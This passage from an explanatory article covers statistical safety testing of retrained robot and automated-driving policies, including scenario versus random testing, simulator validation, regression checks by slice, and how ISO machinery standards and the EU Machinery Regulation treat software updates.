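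Finding more faults doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. A scenario search that found many such faults could improve safety less than ordinary driving that found a few that cause frequent failures.

They compare the two approaches with a simple model. Suppose a single fault makes the car fail in a fraction $q$ of real situations, and the developer removes it completely if any test reveals it. After $t$ tests drawn at random from real use, the expected failure rate is

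$$q\,(1-q)^t .$$

If the developer instead runs $t_i$ tests of each scenario type $i$, and each test reveals the fault with probability $d_i$, the expected rate is

$$q \prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i} .$$

Testing every scenario type equally is more likely to reveal a fault in a rare type, while sampling tests at random from real driving is more likely to reveal one in a common type. In an invented example, 1,000 tests are split equally among 20 types, and a fault causes failures in 2 percent of cases of one type. The 50 tests of that type have a 64 percent chance of revealing the fault. If the type makes up 1 percent of real driving, 1,000 random tests have only an 18 percent chance. If it makes up 30 percent, random tests are almost certain to find the fault, whereas equal testing still has a 64 percent chance because it uses 950 of its tests on other types.

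The result supports extra testing of critical slices, because situations like a hand reaching past a robot arm are dangerous but rare. It also shows why giving many slices the same number of tests can be counterproductive.

The model treats all failures as equally serious. It also assumes that a repair never introduces a new fault, so it overestimates how well both kinds of testing work when the repair is retraining.

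Zhao and colleagues also propose checking that a simulator produces nearly the same failure rate as real roads. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The developer wants 95 percent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The calculated confidence is only 83 percent, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and barely passes.

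But a tolerance of 2 percentage points is very loose when the real rate is 3.4 percent. If the real harm rate near people were 0.5 percent, a simulator that never showed any harm would be well within that tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in practice, and that if failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. The simulated and real rates may also match even when the failures are different.

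Their criticism has partial answers. The critics accept that scenario tests can estimate the remaining risk if the developer knows how common each scenario type is and how situations vary within it. This is the stratified estimate used for robot trials, and importance sampling can help estimate the risk within each type. Under an older proposal, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a car that breaks a fixed requirement fails at once. Otherwise, the assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of its failures and compares the result with a tolerable level of risk. This supplies the missing decision rule, but the estimate still depends on how the scenarios were sampled.

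The criticism matters less for detecting regressions. A developer who runs the old and new software through the same scenarios can see that the new version does worse with pedestrians without knowing how often pedestrians step into the road. That frequency matters for estimating how many people the regression would injure. The developer still needs scenarios that represent the variety within the slice, since they would learn little about other crossings from 50 versions of the same one.

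European rules for automated cars, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). They don't focus on comparing one version with the next, so an update could make a car worse in some situation and still leave it better than a human driver.

### What robot developers measure

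Robot arms and humanoids don't have an obvious human baseline of this kind, because nobody records how often people bump into each other while putting away mugs. The most useful comparison for a developer is therefore with the robot's own previous policy, which Waymo's public figures don't include.

Robot developers divide some of their results into groups, but mostly to measure competence rather than harm. When the American robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced its π0.5 policy in 2025, it reported how well the policy did household tasks in unfamiliar homes and how often it followed instructions about which object to move.

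Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, also released in 2025, covers a different part of safety. It uses hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to test whether the AI models that direct robots recognise dangerous situations and instructions. This can reveal a model that would follow an instruction to put a hot pan on a child's chair. But the benchmark scores answers, not contact forces, so a model can answer every question correctly and still control an arm that pins somebody's wrist. Testers could draw ideas for critical slices from its categories, but those slices would then need physical trials.

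### Standards that work hazard by hazard

Safety engineers divided risks into groups long before robots learned from data. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, the designer first describes the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards in each phase of its life. For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, considering how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. If the risk is too high, the designer changes the machine, adds guards or other protection, and finally warns users about any remaining risk. The process repeats until the risk is acceptable.

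For the mug robot, the list would include the arm trapping a wrist and a glass falling on someone's foot. A good result for one hazard would not cancel a bad result for the other, which is the main idea behind critical slices. But the estimates can be engineering judgements. A designer may rate trapping as "unlikely" without running a set number of trials, so a retrained policy could become four times as likely to trap someone and keep the same rating.

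ISO 10218 applies this approach to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers its installation, including the contact limits discussed earlier. Part 1 applies only to industrial environments and excludes uses where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). A mug robot in someone's home therefore falls outside part 1, although it may work closer to untrained people than any factory robot does.

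Humanoids are another gap in the standards. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

Cutting the power to an arm bolted to a table usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A tester would need separate slices for falls and for stops in different postures, such as while the robot is lifting a box or turning. The separation formula would also have to allow for the area the robot could hit as it falls.

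ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or by other means, including those with arms. It would not cover humanoids in homes or some dangerous jobs, such as carrying molten metal or acid. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025 and as a committee draft by mid-2026, which means the responsible committee reviews the text before wider consultation and a final vote. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt it as a European standard, which began in January 2026.

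### When does an update legally change the machine?

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before they sell it. If the machine's behaviour is designed to evolve, the assessment has to include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from that evolution.

The regulation also covers changes to machines already in use, including changes to their software. A change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

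- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A company that makes such a modification generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including reassessing whether the machine meets the safety requirements.

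Many policy updates would probably not meet this definition. An update doesn't meet the first condition if the manufacturer planned for regular retraining and covered it in the original risk assessment. Suppose a factory retrains its robot without the manufacturer's involvement, and harmful events near people rise from 0.5 to 2 percent of rollouts, as in the invented update. The risk has increased, but the change counts as substantial only if it also requires the kind of new protection described. The employer would still have duties under workplace safety law.

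None of ISO 12100, ISO 10218 and the Machinery Regulation prescribes a statistical comparison of old and new policies, a number of trials or a non-inferiority margin. The regulation does require records of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. These records can show which version was installed when an accident happened, but not whether it was more dangerous than the previous one.

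A comparison by slice could still help a manufacturer comply. The manufacturer has to decide whether an update increases an existing risk, and it can't determine that by reading a learned policy's code. Matched trials of the old and new policies with a dummy hand would provide evidence for that decision, and an inspector could check the results after an injury.
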